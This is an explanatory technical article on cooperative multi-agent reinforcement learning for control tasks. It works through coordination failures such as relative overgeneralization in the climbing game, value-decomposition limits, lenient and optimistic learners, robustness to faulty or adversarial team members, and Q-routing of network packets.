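# Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning for control: coordination failures and robustness to faulty or adversarial agents

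## What is cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what counts as a failure of cooperation?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to act together for a common reward. Engineers study it for control problems spread over many places, such as routing packets through a network, controlling traffic signals along a road, coordinating vehicles at a junction, and holding the voltage steady on a power grid. Each agent usually sees only part of the system, and the outcome depends on what all of them do. Cooperation can therefore fail even when every agent works as designed, because the team may settle on a poor way of working together. A team that has learned to cooperate well can also fail when one member breaks down or falls under someone else's control.

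Reinforcement learning with a single agent is a loop. At each step the agent observes its situation and picks an action; the world moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to find out by trying. The rule it ends up with, from observations to actions, is its policy, and the aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, describe two main families of methods. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in whatever direction raises the reward. Value-based methods learn an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward that follows from action $a$ in state $s$, and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the classic value-based method, corrects its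 estimate after every step:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

The target $y$ is a better-informed estimate that adds the reward $r$ just received and the highest estimate for any action $b$ in the next state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Many algorithms are actor-critic hybrids, in which a learned value estimate (the critic) guides updates to a policy (the actor).

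### Two cars at a crossing

Two cars, A and B, approach a junction on different roads. A building on the corner hides each road from the other, so each car's driving program detects only its own lane and the last few metres before the junction. Both cars receive the same reward, which rises with traffic flow and falls sharply after a crash.

The standard model for this situation is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, the model has these parts:

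- a set of agents, here the two cars;
- a set of states, each a full description of the world, such as the position and speed of both cars;
- a set of actions for each agent, such as go and wait. The agents choose at the same time, and their choices together form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$;
- a transition function, which gives the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$;
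- a team reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, one number that every agent receives and that measures the performance of the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, with a function that gives the probability of each observation;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, or a fixed number of steps after which the episode ends.

A single observation often tells an agent too little. A car that saw headlights a second ago should still act on them, so an agent's policy generally maps its whole history of observations and actions to its next action. The policies of all the agents together make up the joint policy $\pi$. Its value is the expected discounted sum of team rewards,

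$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the team reward at step $t$. The joint policy with the highest $J$ is the shared optimum.

Suppose both cars reach the line at the same moment, and a long queue waits behind A, so that the team gains more when A goes first. Some made-up rewards for that moment:

| | B goes | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes | −10 | 3 |
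| A waits | 2 | 0 |

The shared optimum, with a reward of 3, is for A to go and B to wait. The opposite arrangement, in which A waits and B goes, earns 2. If only A switches, the cars crash and the reward drops to −10. If only B switches, neither car moves and the reward drops to 0. A waiting and B going is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no single agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. With a common reward, the shared optimum is always a Nash equilibrium too, because no change can improve on it. But a Nash equilibrium need not be optimal, so a team can keep earning 2 indefinitely when it could earn 3.

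Finding the shared optimum by brute force is infeasible even for small problems. If each car has two possible observations, two actions and five steps, it has 31 possible observation histories and $2^{31}$ deterministic policies. Two cars then have $2^{62}$ joint policies, or about 4.6 billion billion. Better methods than enumeration exist, but solving a finite Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that worst-case effort grows roughly doubly exponentially. A fully observable problem with one decision-maker takes only polynomial time. In a revision of September 2026, Amato knew of no multi-agent learning algorithm guaranteed to converge to a global optimum under partial observability. Some policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum, provided that all agents learn at the same time on the same data.

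### Learning together, acting apart

The simplest way to train a team is independent learning. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and the team reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This environment keeps changing as the other agents learn. For example, car A may learn that going is safe while car B is still hesitant, and then B learns to go as well. Because of this non-stationarity, Q-learning loses the convergence guarantee it has for one agent in a fully observable environment. Independent Q-learning can still perform well in practice.

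A common reward also makes credit assignment difficult. After a crash, both cars receive −10, which doesn't show which of them should have waited. Designers can instead give each agent a local reward for its own performance, which makes the feedback clearer. However, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) note in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such rewards may not align with the team's goal.

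At the other extreme, one central controller could pick every agent's action. Agents would then not have to guess what their partners will do, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten traffic signals with four settings each have more than a million possible combinations per step. A central controller also needs fast and reliable communication for as long as the system runs.

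Most current work takes a middle course called centralized training with decentralized execution. The algorithm trains in a simulator with access to all agents' observations and actions, and often to the true state. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. The terms cover a range of practices. Gross and colleagues, for example, use "centralized" when all agents share one Q-network that learns from all their experience, and "decentralized" for independent Q-learning.

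Value decomposition is one way to use the extra information. The algorithm builds the team's value estimate from separate estimates, one for each agent, and trains the whole against the team reward. In the earliest deep-learning version, VDN (value decomposition networks), the team estimate is a plain sum:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s own history and $\mathbf{h}$ is the histories of all agents. Since the sum is largest when every term is largest, each agent can pick its own best action and the team still gets the joint action with the highest estimate. QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network that can combine the individual estimates in more complicated ways, as long as the team estimate never falls when an individual estimate rises. Neither form can represent every team task accurately, and errors arise when one agent's best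 action depends on what another does at the same instant, as at the crossing.

MADDPG and MAPPO both train one policy per agent using a critic that receives information from the whole team, and drop the critic after training. MADDPG handles continuous actions such as steering or throttle, and adds random noise to the agents' actions during training so that they explore. MAPPO extends PPO, a popular single-agent method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

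According to Amato, giving critics more central information does not always produce better teams. Under mild assumptions, methods with a centralized critic are theoretically equivalent to those in which each agent learns its own critic, and in experiments they often do about as well and sometimes worse. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* that agents trained centrally form expectations about how their teammates will behave, and that coordination can fail once a teammate stops behaving as expected.

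### When a team falls short, loses ground or fails to recover

A team can miss its best joint outcome even when each agent is individually capable. Gross and colleagues consider teams in which each agent picks the action that its own estimates rate highest. They define a coordination failure in such a team as one caused by incompatible action choices rather than by an individual agent's inability to act well. For example, two cars may both go because each expects the other to wait. In a broader sense, the term also covers stable but inferior habits, such as always letting the same car go first. One known cause of such habits is relative overgeneralization, in which agents prefer actions that work tolerably well with many partner actions over one that works best with the right partner action.

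Gross and colleagues count an episode as a coordination failure when its total reward falls below a threshold. They set the threshold from the same team's rewards in ordinary episodes, either at a number of standard deviations below the mean or at a low quantile. They acknowledge that a low total doesn't show whether the agents clashed or one of them acted poorly. The test also misses a team that collects 2 at the crossing every time, because that team never falls below its own normal level. Detecting this failure requires some outside knowledge of what the best joint policy would earn.

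The other two failures start from a disturbance. A team may lose performance while a member is faulty or hostile, and it may fail to get back to normal once the trouble has passed. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, complain that papers on learned teams often treat robustness and resilience as one thing, and they give each its own formula. Robustness is the reward that a team collects while the disturbance lasts:

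$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,u}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}(G_0 \mid \pi, u, s_0)\,\bigr]$$

Here $G_0$ is the discounted sum of team rewards from the first step on, $u$ is a disturbance drawn from a set of possible ones, and $s_0$ is a starting state drawn from the usual distribution. The joint policy $\pi$ stays fixed, and $u$ acts on it throughout the episode. For resilience the episode starts later, at time $t_u$, in a state $s_u$ to which the disturbance has brought the team:

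$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_u,\,u}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}(G_{t_u} \mid \pi, s_u)\,\bigr]$$

The sum $G_{t_u}$ includes only the rewards from time $t_u$ on, and the inner expectation no longer contains $u$. The disturbance has ended by then, so the expression measures how well the same policy performs from the worse state the disturbance left.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between robustness and resilience with a city's power grid. On an ordinary day, a robust grid runs steadily despite sensor noise, voltage fluctuations and local changes in demand. When an earthquake or a major short circuit blacks out large areas, robustness means how much supply survives during the event, and resilience means how well the grid stabilizes and resumes operation afterwards.

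A team can have either quality without the other. It may recover from almost any starting state and yet fail under steady noise, because small errors keep leading it to choose the wrong actions. Or it may cope well with noise but freeze in a situation that never came up in training. For example, two cars may stop nose to nose in the middle of the crossing, each with a policy that waits for the other to clear.

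Both formulas measure absolute reward, which matters when comparing teams. A team that normally earns 100 and drops to 60 scores higher on robustness than one that normally earns 50 and drops to 49, although it loses 40 and the other loses only 1. So a comparison needs to report the normal reward $J(\pi)$ alongside the other two numbers.

Other papers define resilience differently. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses the term for both absorbing a disruption and recovering from it, and follows the team from the onset of the disruption, through the point of greatest damage, to the end of recovery. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026) describes a measure from infrastructure engineering that adds up the performance lost over time between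 onset and recovery. This measure captures slow recoveries well, but it can only be computed after the whole episode is over, which makes it awkward to use as a training signal. Resilience results under these definitions can't be compared directly with each other or with results from Li and colleagues' formula.

### What can go wrong with a member

A faulty agent is a team member that stops, acts at random or repeats an action because of a malfunction, without aiming to do harm. An adversarial agent is one whose actions serve to lower the team reward. Huh and Mohapatra (2023) separate cooperative settings from adversarial and mixed ones in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their terms, a hijacked teammate makes a cooperative problem partly adversarial, usually without the other agents knowing. Papers don't always distinguish between the terms "faulty" and "adversarial". Mguni and colleagues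 speak of malfunctions throughout, but they test both random faults and a worst-case policy trained to degrade the team as much as possible. An agent following the worst-case policy behaves as an adversarial agent, whatever the cause.

The simplest disturbance is an agent that stops. Its teammates may have learned policies that depend on its contribution, and it can also get in their way, as when a stalled car blocks the road.

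Worst-case actions are a more severe fault than random ones. Li and colleagues model both by mixing a disturbing policy $\hat\pi$ into the learned policy $\pi$, as $\epsilon\hat\pi + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, so that $\epsilon$ is the share of decisions the disturbing policy makes. They use $\epsilon = 0.2$ when they disturb a single agent and 0.1 when they disturb all of them. In the crossing example, suppose the cars follow the shared optimum, worth 3, and car B is disturbed with $\epsilon = 0.2$. If the disturbing policy acts at random, B drives out one time in ten and the expected reward falls to 1.7. If it always picks the worst action, B drives out one time in five and the expected reward falls to 0.4. The inferior equilibrium, in which A waits and B goes, is worth only 2, but the worst B can do there is stay put, so the expected reward falls no further than 1.6. The joint policy that is best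 in normal operation is therefore more fragile when B fails. Robustness also depends on which car fails. With the same worst-case fault in car A, the expected reward is 2.4 for the shared optimum and −0.4 for the inferior equilibrium.

When an agent's observations are corrupted, its policy is unchanged but its inputs are false. The cause can be sensor noise, or an attacker who calculates which small change to an observation will do the most damage. To its teammates, an agent that acts sensibly on false readings may look much like one with a faulty policy. Li and colleagues test six disturbances of observations, six of actions, and one of the environment, such as a change in the mass or velocity of objects.

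False messages can harm only teams that communicate while they act. An agent that reports a blocked road as clear can mislead neighbours whose sensors and programs work correctly, and those neighbours may pass the error on.

All these cases are harder to handle when the other agents don't know which one to distrust. In distributed computing, the study of systems made of many linked computers, an agent is called Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, by fault or by design, and the others don't know which agent it is. If the team could identify that agent, it might work around it. Otherwise, each agent has to be wary of all its teammates, and too much caution reduces performance even when every agent is working properly.

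Researchers mostly study these failures in simulation, and four test environments come up again and again:

- Traffic Junction: cars on a small grid of crossing roads, each with a short field of view, choose at every step whether to move or brake, and collisions cost reward.
- StarCraft battles: in the tasks of *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a separate agent controls each unit of an army in the video game StarCraft II and acts only on its own history of observations and actions.
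- Level-Based Foraging: agents on a grid collect food items, and an item yields only when the skill levels of the agents that pick it up together reach the level of the item.
- SUMO traffic: an open-source road traffic simulator in which the agents typically control signals. The version that Li and colleagues use draws on real traffic data and runs for about 1,000 steps per episode.

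## Why do agents that share one reward settle for less than the best joint policy?

A team stays at an inferior equilibrium because no agent can improve the result alone. It gets there mostly because of early learning, when each agent rates its actions while its partner is still choosing more or less at random. The action that belongs to the best joint policy often earns a low reward with a random partner, so the agent rates it poorly.

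### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, devised a small game in which every step of this process is easy to follow. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same moment, over and over, and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell. Agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column. The rewards below follow the listing by Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*:

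| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The shared optimum is for both to play a, written (a, a), which pays 11. But neither agent knows the table at the start, and each tries its actions about equally often. Against such a partner, the three actions earn on average:

| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
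| Agent 2 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents come to prefer the safe action c, which never yields a reward below 0, so they begin at (c, c) with a reward of 5. This is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to b. Agent 2 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to b. They stop at (b, b) because a lone switch by agent 1 would lower the reward to −30 or 0, and a lone switch by agent 2 would lower it to −30 or 6. The agents in Claus and Boutilier's simulations took exactly this path and stayed at 7.

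The climb can't start until the agents explore less. Suppose each agent acts at random in a share $\epsilon$ of the rounds and otherwise plays its favourite action. Agent 1's step from c to b then raises its expected reward only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.12, because an exploring partner sometimes plays a, and b against a gives a reward of −30. Agent 2's step helps only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.081. Switching to a doesn't help at any $\epsilon$ unless the partner already favours a, so no series of one-sided improvements leads from the safe action to the shared optimum. If both agents do favour a, it remains the better choice for each of them until more than half of all moves are random.

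Claus and Boutilier proved that the probability of playing an equilibrium approaches 1 over time. The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, every agent keeps trying all its actions, and the share of exploratory moves tends to zero. It doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents reach or how bad the worst one is, which the price of anarchy measures. As exploration declines, the agents also become increasingly unlikely to leave an equilibrium, because leaving requires many exploratory moves in a short time.

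Agents can settle for less than the best joint reward even when they know the payoffs. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observe each other's actions after every round and learn a separate value for each joint action. These agents did only slightly better than independent learners on a simple coordination task, because they still choose by averaging those values over what they expect their partner to do. In the related penalty game, (a, a) and (c, c) both give a reward of 10, (b, b) gives 2, a combination of a and c gives a penalty, and all other joint actions give 0. Two agents can settle on (b, b) even after both have learned that a reward of 10 is available.

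### Shadowed equilibria and relative overgeneralization

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give a formal test for the trap. A joint policy $\hat\pi$ shadows an equilibrium $\bar\pi$ if one agent, by deviating alone from $\bar\pi$, can push the team's return below anything that a lone deviation from $\hat\pi$ can cause:

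$$\exists\, i, \pi_i:\quad V(\pi_i, \bar\pi_{-i}) \;<\; \min_{j,\,\pi_j} V(\pi_j, \hat\pi_{-j})$$

Here $V$ is the expected return from a given state, and the subscript $-i$ stands for all agents except $i$. In the climbing game, if one agent deviates from (a, a) or (b, b), the reward can fall to −30, while the worst deviation by one agent from (c, c) still gives a reward of 0. So (c, c) shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself.

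The two cars at the crossing are in a similar position. Each car gets a higher reward on average by waiting if its partner goes or waits at random. Both therefore begin by waiting, which gives a reward of 0. Whether the team ends up with 3 or 2 depends on which car first learns that it can go.

The preference behind the trap is relative overgeneralization. It needs no penalties, as another of Wei and Luke's examples shows:

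| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

With a partner that acts at random, each agent gets an average reward of 3.33 from action a, 3.67 from b and 4.33 from c. Both therefore go directly to (c, c), an equilibrium worth 7, and miss the joint action worth 10.

Wei and Luke note that relative overgeneralization requires at least three actions per agent, which may be why small test problems often miss it. If each agent has only two actions, a and b, let (a, a) be the best joint action and (b, b) the inferior equilibrium. Against a partner that acts at random, agent 1 prefers b only if the reward for (b, a) exceeds the reward for (a, b) by more than the gap between the two equilibria. Agent 2 prefers b only if the reverse is true, with (a, b) exceeding (b, a) by more than the same gap. Both conditions can't hold at once, so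 random partners never draw both agents towards the worse equilibrium.

### Other sources of poor coordination

Teams can also fail because two equilibria are equally good. If (a, a) and (b, b) both give a reward of 10 while (a, b) and (b, a) give 0, each agent can reasonably choose either action, and their choices may not match. This failure is called miscoordination, and avoiding it requires only a way to break the tie. Simple learners often break it by chance, because a small early lead for one action tends to grow. When Matignon and colleagues tested five algorithms on the penalty game with the penalty set to zero, all five found an optimal joint action in every trial. On the climbing game, ordinary Q-learning succeeded in only 16% of 500 trials. Wei and Luke got almost the same rate, with 1,661 successes in 10,000 runs.

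The non-stationarity that learning partners create causes another problem, because an agent can mistake a partner's exploration for a lasting change in policy. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\epsilon$, at least one of them explores with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 19% of rounds with two agents and 65% with ten. The larger the team, the less often it sees what its intended joint policy earns. Exploration can also make a team abandon an optimum it has already found. In one of Wei and Luke's runs on a noisy version of the climbing game, both agents rated action a highest after about 2,000 steps. Further exploration lowered that rating, and by about step 2,500 they had switched to (c, c).

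Credit assignment is a separate problem. Difference rewards make it easier by basing each agent's reward on the change its own action makes to the team's result, but they don't remove relative overgeneralization. The amount they subtract from the team reward doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so c still averages 8 points more than a for agent 1.

### Why adding up individual values misses the best cell

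One might expect centralized training to solve the problem, since the algorithm sees every agent's action. With VDN and QMIX it doesn't, because neither can write down the payoffs that matter. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this game:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| **B** | −6 | 0 | 0 |
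| **C** | −6 | 0 | 0 |

VDN has to express each cell as a sum $Q_1 + Q_2$ of one number per agent. The cells (A, A) and (B, B) therefore add up to $Q_1(A)+Q_2(A)+Q_1(B)+Q_2(B)$, and so do (A, B) and (B, A). The two totals have to be equal, but in the table the first pair adds up to 3 + 0 = 3 and the second to −6 − 6 = −12.

QMIX's monotonic combination is looser but still too restrictive. Agent 1 does better with A than with B when agent 2 plays A, which requires $Q_1(A) > Q_1(B)$. But it does better with B when agent 2 plays B, which requires $Q_1(B) > Q_1(A)$, so no monotonic combination can satisfy both requirements.

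This wouldn't matter if training still ranked the best cell first. A sum of individual values can represent the best policy by giving A the highest value for each agent, but training fits those values to the rewards the agents receive. Playing A beats the alternatives only if the partner plays it more than two times in five, and a partner exploring at random plays it one time in three.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which values such training arrives at. With two agents acting fully at random, the fitted value of a cell is its row average plus its column average minus the average of the whole table. Applied to the climbing game, their formula gives:

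| Fitted value | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **a** | −9.2 | −10.6 | 0.8 |
| **b** | −8.6 | −9.9 | 1.4 |
| **c** | −1.2 | −2.6 | 8.8 |

The central learner assigns −9.2 to the cell worth 11 and 8.8 to the cell worth 5, reproducing the averages that mislead independent learners. Wan and colleagues derive the same expression for monotonic methods.

Simply exploring more does not help either. Wan and colleagues trained a summed value function on a matrix game at exploration rates from 0.01 to 1. At a rate of 0.4, about 35% of runs ended at the best joint action and about 65% at a worse one. Above 0.857, only one outcome remained possible, but the rewards determine whether it is the best one. In the climbing game, fully random play leaves only (c, c), which is not the best joint action.

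### Eight hunters and a penalty for acting alone

The same failure appears in games with many states. In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020) put eight agents and eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid, where each agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. Two agents next to a prey catch it if they choose the catch action in the same step. The team then receives 10, and the prey and both agents leave the grid, so a perfect episode earns 40. If an agent tries to catch a prey alone, the team receives a penalty, whose size the experimenters varied.

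Without a punishment for trying to catch prey alone, VDN learned the task as well as the paper's own method. VDN became unreliable as the punishment grew, and it failed completely from −1.5 on. At −2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all ended with a return of 0, the same return a team earns if nobody tries to catch anything. At that punishment, counting only immediate reward, a partner must join one attempt in six for the attempts to break even. Exploring agents rarely stand beside the same prey and choose to catch it at the same moment, so they learn to leave the prey alone.

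The method that solved the task, DCG, adds values for pairs of agents to the individual ones:

$$Q(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(a_i) + \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$$

The set $E$ contains the pairs of agents that the designer has linked in a graph. Each function $f_{ij}$ is a full payoff table for one pair, so it can assign different values to a joint catch and a lone attempt. A single neural network computes all these tables, so experience with one pair also trains the tables for the others. To find the best joint action, the agents pass messages along the links. Each message lists how much the sender's side of the graph could earn for each of the neighbour's possible actions.

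Every run with a penalty of −2 succeeded when all 28 pairs of agents were linked. When Böhmer and colleagues instead linked the agents in a line, a ring or a star, some runs came close to the optimum and others ended with a return of 0. They suggest that in the failed runs the first lucky catches happened between agents with no link, so no pair table recorded them, and the agents then stopped trying.

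DCG requires either a central controller or communication at every step, so its execution is not decentralized. This suits a power grid better than cars with unreliable radio links. QTRAN, which trains a value function over complete joint actions and then lets agents act separately, also learned this task without communication, but it needed many more samples.

On six StarCraft maps, DCG did about as well as VDN. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that this benchmark probably doesn't involve relative overgeneralization. A good StarCraft score is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a shared optimum when failed attempts are penalized.

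### Optimism, and what noise does to it

When averages mislead, an agent can instead rate each action by the best result it has produced. In the climbing game, a then scores 11, b 7 and c at most 6, so both agents choose a. Distributed Q-learning does this by raising an estimate when a better result comes in and never lowering it, on the assumption that bad results come from a partner's exploration. It also breaks ties between equally good equilibria, because an agent keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher estimate.

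The obvious objection is that in a noisy environment the best result ever seen may have been luck. Two variants of the climbing game test this. In the partly noisy one, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimist that has once seen the 14 rates b above a. In the fully noisy variant every cell pays one of two amounts, and the cells worth −30 on average pay either 5 or −65. Wei and Luke ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each version and counted the runs that ended at the best joint action:

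| | No noise | Partly noisy | Fully noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| SOoN | 10,000 | 9,995 | 8,723 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

The objection clearly holds for pure optimism. Hysteretic Q-learning, which lowers its estimates more slowly than it raises them, works with a little noise but fails with a lot. The two methods that withstand noise are optimistic only under certain conditions. SOoN ("swing between optimistic or neutral") shifts its estimates between the best and the average result depending on how often the best one recurs.

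Lenient learning, Wei and Luke's own method, starts out optimistic and becomes realistic. Each action has a temperature $T$ that falls a little every time the agent chooses it. A result at or above the current estimate always counts, and a worse one counts only with probability

$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta T)},$$

where $\theta$ sets how long the leniency lasts. Early on, the agent ignores most bad results, which are largely its partner's experiments. Later it takes in all of them, and the lucky values fade.

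One reason to discount the lenient scores somewhat is that Wei and Luke tuned $\theta$ separately for each game. The best value fell from ten million without noise to 1,000 with some noise and 10 with full noise, so a designer who doesn't know how noisy the system is would have to find the right value by trial. The figures also depend on tuning more generally. For distributed Q-learning on the partly noisy game, Matignon and colleagues report 7% success, while Wei and Luke report 28%.

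The other reason is that both agents have to be lenient. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an ordinary Q-learner on the noise-free climbing game, only 27 of 10,000 runs reached the best joint action. They left the ordinary learner's settings at their defaults, but the drop is too large for that to matter much. A lenient learner whose partner judges actions by their average reward keeps receiving the penalty until its leniency runs out.

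MaxMax Q-learning, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, carries optimism over to tasks with large state spaces. An agent that can't see its partners' actions can still see that the same action of its own leads to different next states. So it learns to predict the range of possible next states, samples some of them, and updates its estimate as if the best one had followed:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max_{s'}\Bigl[R(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')\Bigr]$$

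When an agent repeats an action in the same state of a deterministic environment, the next state can differ only if its partners act differently. Choosing the best of these next states therefore amounts to assuming that the partners cooperate. Zhu and colleagues report that their method often matches or outperforms earlier ones in tasks prone to relative overgeneralization. They restrict it to deterministic environments because, with random transitions, the best next state could again be due to luck. For example, a vehicle on a wet road could attribute a lucky skid to a neighbour's cooperation.

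### Rewriting the targets, or agreeing beforehand

Wan and colleagues keep individual values, so that agents can act separately, but change the targets those values are trained to fit. In their greedy-based value representation, any joint action worse than the team's current greedy one gets an artificial target a fixed fraction $\alpha$ below the greedy action's value. Suppose a team playing the climbing game is at (b, b), which pays 7, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Every cell worse than 7 then has a target of 6.3, including the two that really pay −30, so trying a no longer looks disastrous and the 11 stands out from the other targets.

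The agents still have to encounter the reward of 11 often enough. By Wan and colleagues' formula, a team of two switches from (b, b) to (a, a) once its exploration rate exceeds 0.34. With ten agents and rewards in the same proportions, the rate would have to exceed 0.93, which is useless in a long task. The researchers therefore store every trajectory that earns more than the currently preferred joint action in a separate memory and replay it with extra weight.

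In matrix games with up to four agents and twelve actions each (20,736 joint actions), their method was the only one tested whose median run found the best joint action at every size. It also solved a predator-prey task at all three punishment levels tested, while VDN, QMIX and QPLEX failed at all of them. QPLEX can in principle represent any payoffs consistent with separate action choices, but this ability evidently doesn't help much if the agents can't gather the data to learn those payoffs.

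*Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses the root of the problem, which is that each agent wrongly expects its partners to act differently than they will. During training, the agents keep a set of tentative joint actions and revise them in rounds, in a fixed order, so that agent 3, for example, takes into account the current choices of agents 1 and 2. When no agent has further revisions to make, each agent's expectations match what the others will do. In the practical version, neural networks learn to produce the agreed result directly, and the agents share random numbers when they act so that their choices fit together.

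Their hardest test has three agents that each choose a number between −10 and 10. The reward has a broad hill with a peak of 0 and a steep one with a peak of 10. On the narrowest version of the steep hill, agents using negotiated reasoning earned 9.71 on average, while the five other methods all finished slightly below 0. A lenient method did almost as well when the steep hill was twice as wide and therefore easier to hit by accident, scoring 9.54 against 9.60 for negotiated reasoning.

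### Where the guarantees stop

Several of these methods have been proven to reach the shared optimum, but the proofs assume conditions that few control problems meet. The proof for distributed Q-learning covers deterministic games in which every agent observes the full state. The proof for MaxMax Q-learning requires a deterministic environment and agents whose predictions and value estimates are perfect. Greedy-based value representation has a guarantee that requires sufficient exploration, and real agents must also estimate which joint actions are better than the current one. A version that became more cautious when its estimates were uncertain did worse on some hard StarCraft maps.

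Sheng and colleagues prove convergence for a finite set of joint actions, a known model of the world and the fixed order of negotiation. The neural version in their experiments does not use a known model, so the theorem does not apply to it. With coordination graphs, message passing is guaranteed to converge only if the graph has no loops. Yet some runs failed on the line and star graphs, which have no loops, while every run succeeded on the fully linked graph, which has many.

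Routers and vehicles observe only part of their system, and queues, weather and other traffic add noise. Amato knew of no global guarantee for such partially observed systems, so only experiments support using any of these remedies there.

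## Why do learning routers overload the network they share?

Learning routers overload a link when each counts only the delay to its own packets and ignores the delay they cause to other traffic. A common reward removes this conflict of interest but makes it hard for a router to tell how its own choices affected the result.

A packet is a small block of data with a destination address. Each router holds arriving packets in a queue and forwards the one at the front to a neighbouring router. In Dec-POMDP terms, each router is an agent whose action is the choice of neighbour. It observes the packet's destination and perhaps the length of its own queues. The team's goal is usually a short average delivery time.

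Conventional protocols send each packet along the shortest path, measured by the number of links or by fixed link weights. This is the best policy when the network is nearly empty, but it works badly when the network is busy because many shortest paths cross the same few links.

### Q-routing

Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks* (1993), put a separate Q-learner into every router. Router $x$ keeps a table of estimates $Q_x(d,y)$, each the expected time to deliver a packet to destination $d$ by way of neighbour $y$, including the wait in $x$'s own queue. As soon as $x$ forwards a packet, $y$ replies with its own best estimate of the remaining time, $t = \min_z Q_y(d,z)$. If the packet waited $q$ in the queue and took $s$ to cross the link, $x$ corrects its estimate:

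$$Q_x(d,y) \leftarrow Q_x(d,y) + \eta\,\bigl(q + s + t - Q_x(d,y)\bigr)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ was usually 0.5. Suppose $x$ expects delivery via $y$ to take 20. The packet waits 6 at $x$ and takes 1 to cross to $y$, which estimates 9 more to the destination. These add up to 16, so $x$ moves its estimate halfway from 20 to 16, giving 18. If its estimate for another neighbour is 17, $x$ sends the next packet for that destination through that neighbour instead. Routers don't need a map of the network, because each learns about congestion further along the route from its neighbours' estimates, one hop at a time.

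Boyan and Littman's most detailed results come from a 36-node network, an irregular 6 × 6 grid whose two halves are joined by only two bridges, one along the top and one in the centre. At low load, Q-routing did about as well as shortest-path routing once it had learned the network. As the load increased, shortest-path routing overloaded two central nodes and delivery times rose sharply. Q-routing moved part of the traffic to the longer route across the top and broke down only at a much higher load.

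When the load fell again, Q-routing adapted much more slowly and never returned to the shortest paths. A router corrects its estimate only for the neighbour it uses. Suppose the heavy load left an estimate of 18 for the central route, while the detour takes 12. The central route is now empty and would take 8, but the router keeps choosing the detour and so never corrects its estimate for the central route.

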